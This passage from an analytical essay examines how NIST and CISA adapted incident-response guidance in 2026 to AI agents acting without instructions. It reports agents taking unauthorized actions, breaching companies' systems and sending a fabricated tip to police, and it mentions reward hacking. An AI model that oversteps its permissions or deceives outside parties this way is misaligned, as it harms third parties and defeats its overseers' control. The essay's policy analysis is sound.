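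A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga made this case in a December TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, and that about half had reached an outside party. He himself counted more than 80 incidents. None of the organizations he listed as victims had been training or testing an AI agent when they were affected, so none were in the guidance's main audience.

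The Mitiga executive also pointed out that evidence can disappear before the victim learns of a breach. Many organizations keep their logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia so late that such an organization would have had only about a week left to save its logs. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time many of the logs would have been deleted. He wants organizations to keep logs longer and to put notification terms in their contracts with AI suppliers.

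His firm has an obvious interest in persuading potential victims that they need more security. His own advice also weakens the claim that they have no guidance to follow. He tells them to report an agent's break-in as a cybersecurity incident, because "from your side it is an intrusion", and the existing handbook covers intrusions in detail. But an ordinary victim has no reason to suspect that the intruder is an AI agent whose developer could explain what it did.

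The criticism is more serious when no intrusion occurs. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. The police had no damaged computer to examine, and their usual procedure for a false tip is presumably to look for the person who sent it. The October definition covers this event from Anthropic's side, but neither it nor the cyber handbook would have helped a detective decide what to ask.

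The new terms may reach more organizations through lawyers than through security agencies. In the National Law Review, Frances Green predicts that "control incident" and "near-miss" will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and that the voluntary practices are likely to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A company could then require its AI supplier to report a control incident within days. Such a requirement would not help a police department or the operator of a government website if they had no contract with the developer.

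### The workshop report and the November alert

On 2 November NIST published its report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people had attended. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Two months before the Hugging Face attack, workshop participants had already found several problems with using ordinary incident response for agents. Like the Japan AI Safety Institute, they saw that isolating one machine may not contain an agent. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can behave differently the next time, according to ExecutiveGov.

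The report concluded that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI. This is stronger than anything in the October introduction, which emphasizes how much the new practices draw on old ones. But NIST wrote the report after the July attack, so the wording may reflect the attack as well as the events of May.

NIST's plans are more cautious. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute will update Special Publication 800-61 and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible Part B would address misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This largely keeps the division that Raunak and Cihon presented in May. Part B would cover both AI acting without instructions and criminals using AI, although responders need to look for a person only in the second case. NIST set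 no deadlines. It published the handbook's last two editions in 2012 and 2025.

On 30 November CISA issued an alert about human attackers using AI. It had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate parts of a cyberattack. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk quotes CISA's judgement that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use. They let attackers work faster and against more targets. CISA recommended reducing exposure to the internet, improving detection and rehearsing response plans.

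The old category fits these attacks well. A person chose the target and used a tool, and the defences CISA recommends should work whether or not the tool contains a language model. The alert is therefore not evidence that CISA had forgotten October's definition. But a security officer who sees a very fast intrusion just after reading the alert will probably assume that a criminal is behind it, although an uninstructed agent could look much the same at that point.

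CISA's reporting form changed in the same direction. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, while a rule on mandatory reporting was still waiting for White House review. More detail about methods will help with most intrusions, including some by agents. CISA could not tell from that detail alone whether anyone had ordered an intrusion.

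### Adaptation or one more category

On one reading, the agencies adapted within three months, which was fast for organizations that had taken 13 years to revise a handbook. By 16 October they had named a danger that most American guidance for responders had omitted or treated as a design failure. They had recognized that the AI system could be the source of the trouble, included actions unrelated to computer security, and asked developers to explain their agents' conduct.

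The other reading is that they added one category to the cyber repertoire. They kept the handbook's stages, the framework's codes and the required report to CISA. A year before the attack, the AI Action Plan had told NIST to add AI to existing response doctrine, and NIST presented the October document as progress on that instruction. Its staff had also listed reward hacking and held a workshop before July. The attack may have given them a convincing example and a reason to hurry, but they already had much of the idea.

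Both readings can explain the definition's wording, since extending a procedure is one way to adapt. They differ more in their predictions.

| What happens next | If the agencies adapted | If they extended the cyber repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| An agent causes trouble without breaking into a computer | The developer reports it, and CAISSI investigates | Few people report it, and no agency clearly owns it |
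| A victim reports an intrusion of unknown origin | Staff ask early whether an agent could have acted uninstructed | Staff look for an attacker and learn of the agent from its developer |
| NIST revises its handbook | Part B appears at about the same time as Part A | Part A appears first, and Part B is late or never appears |
| Agencies hold exercises | Some scenarios have no adversary | Nearly all scenarios begin with an attacker |

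The evidence up to early December fits the second reading better. The definition was new, but CISA's form and alert concentrated on attackers, and guidance on unintended actions outside training and testing was still only a possibility. However, the evidence covers only seven weeks, and large agencies could hardly have retrained their staff in that time. Allison expected deep change only after an undeniable failure that brought in outsiders and new people. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and the agencies' public response was mostly guidance.

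CISA may have deliberately prioritized attacks by people using AI, which could explain part of the pattern. Those attacks were numerous, and CISA had good reason to put them ahead of a danger seen mostly in a few laboratories' tests. But neither its alert nor the October document compares the two dangers, so it is hard to know whether anyone ranked them. A lack of information explains more of the delay before July than of what followed, because the companies had disclosed dozens of cases by autumn.

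Political and commercial interests probably helped make the guidance voluntary. The agencies wrote it to help the AI industry, members of a NIST consortium commented on it, and a company that trains agents would usually prefer voluntary reporting to compulsory reporting. These interests explain the definition less well, because a company trying to keep its record clean would not have chosen a definition that counts incidents in which nobody outside the company was harmed.

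Extending the cyber repertoire may also have been the right decision. Security teams can start using a practice with a familiar code immediately, whereas a separate system for AI incidents would need its own staff and training. Brode's team took the same approach to fire damage, but the nuclear planners dropped the team's work because their existing measure seemed good enough. The cyber category will seem good enough whenever an agent breaks into a computer. An event like the false tip in Philadelphia is a better test of the category, because someone in the police department would have to suspect an AI agent without any sign of a hack, and then know whom to call.
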